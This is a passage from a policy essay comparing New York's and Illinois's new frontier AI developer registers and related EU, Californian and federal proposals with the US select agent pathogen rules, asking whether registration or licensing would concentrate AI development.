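Both the register and its regulator are new. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, registration opened on 10 November and companies have until 1 January to complete it. The attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November.

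The duties may grow. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and according to Spangler, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The select agent rules grew similarly, from a short registration form in 1997 to requirements for guards and background checks.

Illinois has copied New York's filing duty almost word for word in a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026). As in New York, the duty starts on 1 January 2027 and the penalty is $1,000 a day, but Illinois requires companies to renew every year, according to the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly. From 2028, large developers must also pay for an independent audit each year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit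 will probably cost far more than the filing. Auditors will check whether a company is complying with the law, but the company doesn't need their approval before it trains or releases a model.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws in effect a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That seems right for published safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It is less true of registration, which California does not require.

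### Who tracks the computing clusters?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to creating a federal register of large clusters. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, their security and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

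The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second within one data centre, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take 29 days. The threshold therefore covered sites where one company could train a frontier model in about a month, but not ordinary data centres, which were much more numerous.

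In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have disclosed large training runs and computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months, and then answered the department's questions. They would not have had to wait for approval. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, and Commerce appears never to have adopted the rule.

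Companies can also rent clusters, so another approach is to require the clusters' owners to check their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computation, keep records and report risky cases to the government. Banks do something similar to detect money laundering. Cloud companies already track how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing, so they can spot a very large training run without reading the customer's data.

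In January 2024, Commerce proposed a narrower version that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. That proposal also appears to have stalled, so cloud companies have no general federal duty to report who is training large models on their machines.

A cloud rule would have the same gap as the original pathogen rule, which covered only transfers. A company that trained on its own chips would have no supplier to report it. The 2023 order closed that gap by covering anyone who possessed a large cluster, much as Congress extended the pathogen rule to possession in 2002. A customer could also split a training run between several cloud companies to keep each part below the threshold, although training across distant sites is slower and harder to manage.

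Under the EU's energy efficiency rules, operators of data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts report the centres' size and their energy and water use. These reports could be a starting point for a list of large clusters, but they don't show who is training which models.

The most drastic proposal on data centres in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate in March. The bill would not require anyone to register, and existing owners would keep what they had already built.

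### The registry and the licence

Registration of developers was an academic proposal before any state adopted it. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted the government to require developers to disclose confidentially how they had trained each large model and what it could do, and to bar companies from offering unregistered models. They saw the registry as a way for the government to find out what models existed before deciding how to regulate them.

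New York and Illinois have adopted part of this idea. Both will publish a list and forbid large developers to operate unless they are on it. But they register companies, while Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to register models along with technical information about them. There is still no national registry. Cuéllar later co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, but the law California passed three months later has no registry either.

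Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed combining registration and reporting, which would let regulators see what developers were doing, with safety standards for frontier models and a way to enforce them. The enforcement options they discussed ranged from voluntary commitments to a licence for releasing a model, and possibly another for training one. They also acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and that companies might gain too much influence over the regulator. Europe and three American states now require reporting by law, but none of them requires a licence.

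China has gone further with public services. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to submit a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In practice, they need the agency's approval. Many services have still entered the market: the agency reported 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had registered that year. These figures do not show how many applicants gave up or failed. The system is a poor model for controlling dangerous training runs because it applies at public release, has no compute threshold, and has political content as one of its main concerns.

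### What Congress is considering

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that didn't take part could not release its model, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to provide requested material before release, but the bill sets no explicit pass mark. It therefore falls between registration and licensing, though officials would decide when a developer had provided enough and could delay a release for a long time.

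A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block would be weaker than a licensing requirement if companies could release models until the government objected, but nearly the same if they had to submit each model and wait for an answer.

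House members have mostly worked on disclosure. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). On a plain reading, that could suspend the New York and Illinois registers soon after they open. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

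Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote that draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are continuing duties, like those in Illinois. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said they were aimed at a "handful of companies".

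The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The pause would last until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. If developers then had to pass a review before continuing, the pause would become a licensing system. The bill's level of support was unclear when it was announced, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and it has not become law.

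### From notification to licensing

There appears to be no official count of the developers these laws cover. Commerce's 2024 estimate of at most 15 companies used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws. More companies have probably crossed it since, but the revenue test excludes some of them, so 5 to 20 is a reasonable guess for New York. The state's published list should show the actual number in 2027. The European duty probably covers more developers, because the research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, though several came from the same developers.

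The table compares the main filing schemes with the select agent rules.

| Scheme and status | Who must file, and trigger | What they file | May work start before approval? | Small firms | Penalties | Firms covered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Yes | No exemption | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m | Perhaps 10–30 | Notification |
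| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Public safety documents, incident reports | Yes | Fewer duties below $500m revenue | Up to $1m per violation | Perhaps 5–20 large developers | Disclosure, no register |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Owners, addresses, contacts; a fee | Yes, after filing | Need not register below $500m | $1,000 a day; up to $3m for repeat violations | Perhaps 5–20 | Registration |
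| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in New York | As in New York, every year; audits from 2028 | Yes, after filing | As in New York | As in New York | Perhaps 5–20 | Registration |
| 2023 order and Commerce reporting proposal, lapsed | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of clusters above 10²⁰ a second | Training plans, security, test results; cluster location and size | Yes | Only through the thresholds | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | At most 15 | Notification |
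| Commerce cloud proposal, stalled | Cloud companies with foreign customers | Reports of large training runs | Yes | Few | Fines or prison | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Notification by the supplier |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, pending | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Material for federal testing | Training yes; release only after taking part | Only through the threshold | At least $1m a day | Perhaps 5–25 | Between registration and licensing |
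| Select agent rules, in force | Anyone who keeps a listed agent | Facility, staff, work and security plans | No | Small amounts of toxin exempt | Fines or prison | 230 institutions in 2024 | Licensing |

None of the European or American AI laws resembles the select agent procedure. New York's is the closest in form, since a large developer must file before it operates and keep its filing up to date. But the state only records a company's owners, while the FBI checks anyone who owns half or more of a company that wants to hold select agents. A pathogen laboratory also needs approval to add a room, whereas New York's filing covers the whole company, so a registered developer can train a new kind of model or build another cluster without asking for permission.

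A new AI developer would therefore not face a wait like the years some pathogen research institutions spent waiting for a certificate. The licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed could create such a delay, depending on how fast the regulator worked and at what stage a developer had to apply. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let a newcomer train its model before the government got involved.

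## Would registration concentrate AI development in the same way?

Registration as New York and Illinois have designed it probably won't concentrate AI development much. Filing costs little compared with training a frontier model, and developers don't have to wait for approval after they file. A licence could concentrate the field, especially if it were required above a fixed amount of computation and computation kept getting cheaper. Pathogen research helps identify which features of a rule keep newcomers out, but it is little help in estimating how many a rule would keep out of AI.

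### Compliance costs and AI budgets

Fixed costs hurt small pathogen laboratories because they were large relative to the laboratories' budgets. Universities told the CDC that the select agent rules would cost them $1 million to $4 million in the first year. The table compares that cost with several budgets. No AI register costs nearly as much, since filing requires no guards or alarms, so the table shows the burden of a much more expensive rule.

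| Budget | Size | A $1m bill | A $4m bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NIH grant, 2024 | $573,000 | 175% | 698% |
| Arcee's main training run, 2026 | $20m | 5% | 20% |
| MiniMax's research computing, one year | $141m | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Z.ai's research computing, one year | $216m | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Most expensive training run (assumed) | $400m | 0.25% | 1% |
| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | 0.01% | 0.04% |

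The 2024 grant figure comes from Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment*, which put the 2025 average higher, at over $622,000. The 2024 figure is safer to use because NIH (2026) attributed the rise partly to paying for more awards up front, and because the National Cancer Institute's 2025 awards are not comparable with earlier ones, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*. A university can spread the bill over many grants, but even across ten average grants it would take 17% to 70% of the money.

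Arcee is a small American developer of open models, which anyone can download. According to VentureBeat, it committed nearly half the money it had raised to one 33-day training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market, and Denain and Wu (2026) analysed those disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The cost of the most expensive run is less certain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4. The $400 million in the table is an assumption. The Anthropic figure is from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

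Even a small AI developer could afford the cost more easily than a typical laboratory, but adding 20% to the cost of its biggest project could still deter investors. Current laws would not require Arcee to pay it, though. According to Interconnects, Arcee's model uses 13 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion). That is less than a seventh of the European threshold for notification and about a seventy-fifth of the American one. At Arcee's cost per operation, even a run at the European threshold would cost about $150 million, three times what the company had raised in total.

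### Waiting and vetting

Delays from registration could harm newcomers more than its cost. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it more than doubles in six months, so a newcomer that planned to match the leaders and then waited half a year for permission would start with less than half the computation it needed.

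If every new model needed permission, incumbents and newcomers would both have to wait, but incumbents could use the time better. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all used most of their research computing for work other than the final training of released models, such as experiments and generating data. OpenAI's final runs accounted for only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. A company with a steady research programme can keep its chips busy while a regulator decides, but one that has rented a cluster for a single run may have no other use for it. If the 2,048 chips Arcee used each cost $4 an hour, leaving them idle for two months would cost about $12 million, nearly a quarter of what the company had raised.

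No current American or European law creates such a delay, so this is a warning about licensing.

Staff vetting isn't a comparable burden for AI developers either, because New York and Illinois don't require it. If a future law required checks, their cost would hardly matter. Vetting for the most dangerous pathogens can cost more than $2,000 per person, while OpenAI earns roughly $6.5 million in revenue per employee, according to Epoch AI. Delays could matter more, as they did in pathogen research, but AI developers could have new staff work on small models while they wait for clearance.

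### Escape below the threshold

Some scientists avoided the select agent rules by switching to unlisted organisms. AI developers would have more ways to avoid registration. They can train a model just below the threshold, adapt one that someone else trained, or copy what works at the frontier. One way to copy is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and it can save a follower much of the leader's experimentation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model.

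Being able to avoid registration by staying below the threshold helps small companies, but it doesn't necessarily help competition at the frontier. If registering became expensive, many developers might compete below the threshold while only a few incumbents worked above it. A count of all AI developers would not show this concentration, just as a count of all microbiologists would not show people leaving select agent research.

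A regulator could test for avoidance by comparing the number of models trained with half to one times the threshold to the number trained with one to two times the threshold. If the largest models are well above the threshold, the two counts should be similar, because each doubling in size has historically contained roughly the same number of models. Many more models in the lower range would suggest that developers were deliberately staying under the threshold.

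Developers might also try to escape the rules by moving abroad, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the risks of licensing and disclosure rules. But a developer that moved its engineers overseas would still be covered if it offered a large enough model in Europe, New York or Illinois, so it would have to give up its customers there to escape.

### Who pays, and who does the work for others

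Federal money helped universities build pathogen laboratories and probably hid some of the rules' effect on entry. Private investment could also hide the effect of AI registration. If seven companies reached the frontier by 2029 with a register, but ten would have done so without one, the number of frontier developers would still rise and the register would look harmless. Growth in the published lists after January 2027 will therefore be weak evidence that registration deters nobody.

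Smaller AI developers are also less protected because their funding is private. The government ultimately paid much of the compliance cost of developing drugs and vaccines against select agents. An AI developer has to recover the cost from its customers, which is easier for a company with millions of them.

Outsourcing would let AI start-ups work without registering, much as it does in pathogen research. A start-up can have a contract research organisation test its anthrax vaccine without holding its own certificate. Similarly, an AI start-up can pay to use a registered developer's model, or build on an open one, without training anything large enough to register. This keeps the market for applications open, while the training of the largest models remains concentrated among a few developers. Start-ups' dependence on those developers may be worse than in pathogen research, because a model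 developer may well sell a product that competes with the start-ups it supplies, whereas a contract laboratory doesn't usually sell vaccines that compete with its clients'.

### How many developers a threshold catches

Today's thresholds spare small developers mainly because so much computation is expensive, and that protection will weaken as prices fall. If a run at the American threshold costs $140 million today and the price of computation halves every two years, a $4 million compliance bill would rise from 3% of the cost of the run to 11% in four years and 46% in eight. The rule could eventually burden newly covered companies much as the pathogen rules burdened laboratories, even if the expense was trivial for the first companies it covered.

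Two forecasts suggest how quickly the number of models above each threshold could grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 90% prediction intervals. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) bases its ranges on a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
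| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30–40% of it to training released models, then divided that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times larger received about ten times as much computation in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contained about the same number of models.

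A fixed threshold catches more models every year as the largest model grows. The forecast has roughly 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. About 15 new models a year therefore exceed the threshold when the largest model is ten times the threshold, and about 30 do when it is a hundred times the threshold.

The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Every actual count for 2020–2023 fell within the predicted range, but that is a weak test because Kumar and Manning built their model with data from those years. The estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence. They predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI found 24. Both forecasts count only notable models, so they probably miss some less prominent ones that a threshold would catch.

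Companies would register, however, and one company can train many models. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the models. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the median forecast would imply about nine developers above 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 and about 30 at the end of 2028. The 2028 figure is probably too high, because much of the growth will come from incumbents releasing more models. It also includes developers that may never offer a large model in the United States.

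The revenue test in New York and Illinois also protects small companies. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $4 million bill would be 0.8% of that revenue, however cheap computation became. Europe has no such test for its notification duty, so its computing threshold is more likely to cover small companies unless the Commission raises it.

### The argument over entrenchment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023. They begin with enforcement. A malicious developer would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers.

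Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of falling costs. The cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took only 384 chips and two months, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing could delay the spread of a given capability by a few years at most.

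In the meantime, only a handful of companies would be allowed to build the most advanced models. Thousands of products built on those models might share the same security flaw, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's AI system might face the same system at every other employer. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to a register that cannot turn anyone away. Their worry about regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, still applies, because incumbents will know the regulator best and New York's office can add duties later. They also mention OpenAI's support for licences above a compute threshold, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals out, since a company that feared dangerous models might support the same rule.

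In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, defends a light version of registration. A developer would not have to meet any standard or run any test. Its confidential disclosures would include which tests it had run and what it knew about the model's risks. The registration threshold would start just above the largest model at the time, because officials know least about models beyond that point.

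Disclosure of this kind should take little extra work, since a competent developer already has most of the information. But Hadfield would also require commercial customers to check that a model was registered, and the government could suspend a registration if it found a serious enough danger. This "off-switch", as she calls it, would give the regulator some of the power of a licensing body. Suspensions would hurt newcomers more, because a company with only one model would lose all its sales, while an incumbent with five could keep selling the other four.

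Others think computing costs already decide who can compete. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* also says that the most capable models are out of reach for all but the best-resourced technology companies. Brookings calls computing power both "the engine and the moat". On this view, requiring developers to file a form and pay a fee would make no practical difference to who can compete.

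This argument is persuasive for the current registers. But a heavier rule could still do harm despite high computing costs, because each potential entrant matters more in a field with few companies. Measured by the number of models each developer had on Epoch AI's 2025 list, the Herfindahl index is about 0.14, equivalent to seven equal-sized developers. For pathogen research, measured by approved people, it is at least about 0.006. Adding an eighth equal-sized developer to seven would lower the index by an eighth, while adding one institution to the 230 that hold select agents would hardly change it.

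Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs is also compatible with rising costs at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training is growing about 3.5-fold a year, while the cost of matching any particular older model falls. Computing costs are therefore a good reason to expect little harm from a threshold at the frontier, but they don't justify leaving that threshold unchanged for a decade.

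Neel Guha and colleagues add a different objection in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. A rule can fail to reduce the risk it was meant to address ("regulatory mismatch"), or it can damage something else society cares about ("value conflict"). They check registration, disclosure, licensing and audits for both problems, and warn that none is a cure-all.

New York's register may have the first problem, a mismatch between the rule and the risk. A list of owners and addresses does not make a model safer, though it may help officials find the responsible company after an accident. A compute threshold can also miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when somebody adds new tools to it. Concentration is an example of the second problem, a conflict between values. Making a rule stricter to fix the mismatch can worsen this conflict, as happened with pathogens. Guards do more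 than a register to stop a break-in, but they also cost far more.

### Does data protection law predict better?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier, and it applied to privately funded software companies. It did not require government permission to launch a product.

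In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps halved in the following quarters. The exits may have mattered little, since a developer can easily withdraw an app that hardly anyone uses. The fall in entry is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

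Janßen and colleagues also estimated that the regulation reduced users' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. That figure is less certain than the fall in entry because it depends on a model of which apps people would have wanted. It also leaves out the value of better privacy.

These findings cover entry and exit, but not the largest companies' market share. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured the shares of vendors that supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics to more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration rose by 17%.

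A shrinking market can become more concentrated even if no vendor closes. Suppose one large vendor serves 80 websites and four small vendors serve 20 each. The large vendor loses four customers and each small one loses five. Total use falls from 160 to 136, or 15%, while the large vendor's share rises from 50% to 56% and the Herfindahl index rises from 0.31 to 0.36.

The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, when vendor use and concentration had roughly returned to their earlier levels. But it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A study of AI registration that stopped after a few months could therefore exaggerate the long-term effect.

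In slides about *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg suggest two reasons why a privacy law might favour large companies. Large companies have more resources for compliance, and business customers may prefer them because their products are better. Customers are unlikely to have affected concentration in pathogen research, where most laboratories worked for funders or the public, but they could matter a great deal in AI. A bank that worries about its own liability may choose a well-known developer even if a start-up's model is equally good and lawful.

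Hadfield's plan to make customers check the register could either strengthen or weaken that preference. Under the data protection law, a website had to judge whether a vendor's practices were safe. With a register, a customer would check whether the developer was listed, and a little-known developer could point to its entry as proof that it had met its obligations. The effect would depend on how quickly a newcomer could register.

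For registers that only require filing, data protection law is the better guide to how companies and customters might react. But its measured effects can't be applied directly to AI, because it covered tiny app developers as well as the largest companies, while the AI registers leave small companies out. A fall in entry of anything like 47% would be very surprising under New York's rules, but much less so if lawmakers extended expensive duties to every company that built or adapted a model.

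If an AI licence required inspections, secure sites and vetted staff, the pathogen rules would be a better guide to its effects than data protection law, which required none of these in advance.

### Owners of computing clusters

A register of large computing clusters would resemble the pathogen register more closely. A data centre, like a laboratory, is a physical site that inspectors can visit, and it is hard to move or hide. But registering a data centre would cost very little compared with building one. A one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, so a $4 million registration cost would be about 0.01% of that.

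Small clusters would be far below the threshold for a register like the one President Biden's 2023 order envisaged, which covered clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Arcee used 2,048 newer chips that were about twice as fast as H100s, according to VentureBeat, so its cluster was only about 4% of the threshold. Like the threshold for models, though, the one for clusters would become easier to reach over time. If chips doubled in speed every two years, a cluster of 25,000 of the latest chips would reach it after four years.

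Access to chips is a much bigger obstacle for new owners than registration paperwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This narrow supply chain would make a register easier to check, because officials could compare owners' filings with chip sales, much as the select agent programme can compare an institution's records with the shipments the programme approved.

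Most developers will never own a large cluster, so the greater danger comes from rules that make cloud companies responsible for their customers. Suppose a cloud company expects to earn $2 million from a start-up but would owe a $50 million penalty if the start-up turned out to be dangerous. If it puts the chance of that at 5%, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and it will refuse the business. It might put the chance at 1% for a customer it has known for years, which makes the expected penalty only $500,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a cloud company could shut out newcomers without the government rejecting anyone.

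Some cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, also develop models, so requiring them to ask about a customer's training plans could give them useful information about a rival. Brookings argues for openness at the chokepoints of AI, including data and computing power. A cloud rule could support that openness by having customers send their plans directly to the government, while the cloud company reported only each customer's identity and computing use. The rule could also give cloud companies legal protection when they serve customers whose identity they have properly checked.

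Registering sites is easier to enforce than licensing developers, but it covers only large training runs. Falcon was trained on 384 chips, less than half a percent of the number in a cluster that the 2023 order covered. To detect runs of that size, a government would have to monitor many ordinary data centres, which is the surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

### Design choices that matter most

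Requiring developers to get permission affects entry more than what they have to disclose on a registration form. If they only have to notify officials, they can keep training while officials read the notice. If lawmakers decide that some models are too dangerous to release without approval, they can still let developers train and test them in secure conditions first. A newcomer could then learn and raise money while it waited, which would limit the harm from delay. Requiring approval only before release would not help if the training itself were dangerous, for example because someone could steal the model before its release.

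Any permission system needs a deadline with consequences for missing it. Under the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology, the review board is supposed to make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable, which gives applicants little protection against delay. A firmer rule would approve an application automatically after, say, 60 days unless the regulator gave written reasons for extending the review once. If the regulator is short of staff, automatic approval could let dangerous projects through without proper review. Without automatic approval, though, the shortage would delay applicants, and small ones are least able to withstand delays.

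Thresholds need regular updates. Kumar and Manning tested one option, a threshold that moves with the frontier. At the start of each quarter, for example, a regulator could cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, instead of a growing number. It would exempt developers behind the frontier, which are often small companies.

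A threshold that rises with the largest model could exempt models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so when the largest model uses 10²⁸. One company could also release its rivals from the rules by training a single enormous model. Combining fixed and relative thresholds would probably work better. Developers above a fixed threshold would file a short notice, and only those near the frontier would have expensive duties, unless tests showed that a smaller model was dangerous.

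Shared registered facilities could lower the cost of entry if regulation became heavier. A public computing centre or a cloud company could meet the security requirements once, and its users would register only their projects. The Harvard biodefence centre did something similar for pathogen research. A shared AI facility would need to accept companies with no track record, or it would mainly help incumbents' existing partners.

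Academics need computing power more than they need exemptions like New York's. At the prices in the earlier example, an average 2024 NIH grant spent entirely on computing would buy about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of 10²⁶. Narayanan and Kapoor want a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate advanced models. Public computing grants and access to companies' models would help achieve that more than another exemption would. Hadfield's confidential register would do little to help outside researchers unless officials could share some of its contents with them.

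Finally, regulators should publish entry and exit figures from the first year, which the select agent programme took more than a decade to start doing. An AI register could report how many companies applied, joined, withdrew and left, why they left, and how long each decision took. If developers also reported their total training computation in confidence, the regulator could publish the Herfindahl index every year without revealing any company's figure. Publication should start before the heavier duties do, to provide a baseline.
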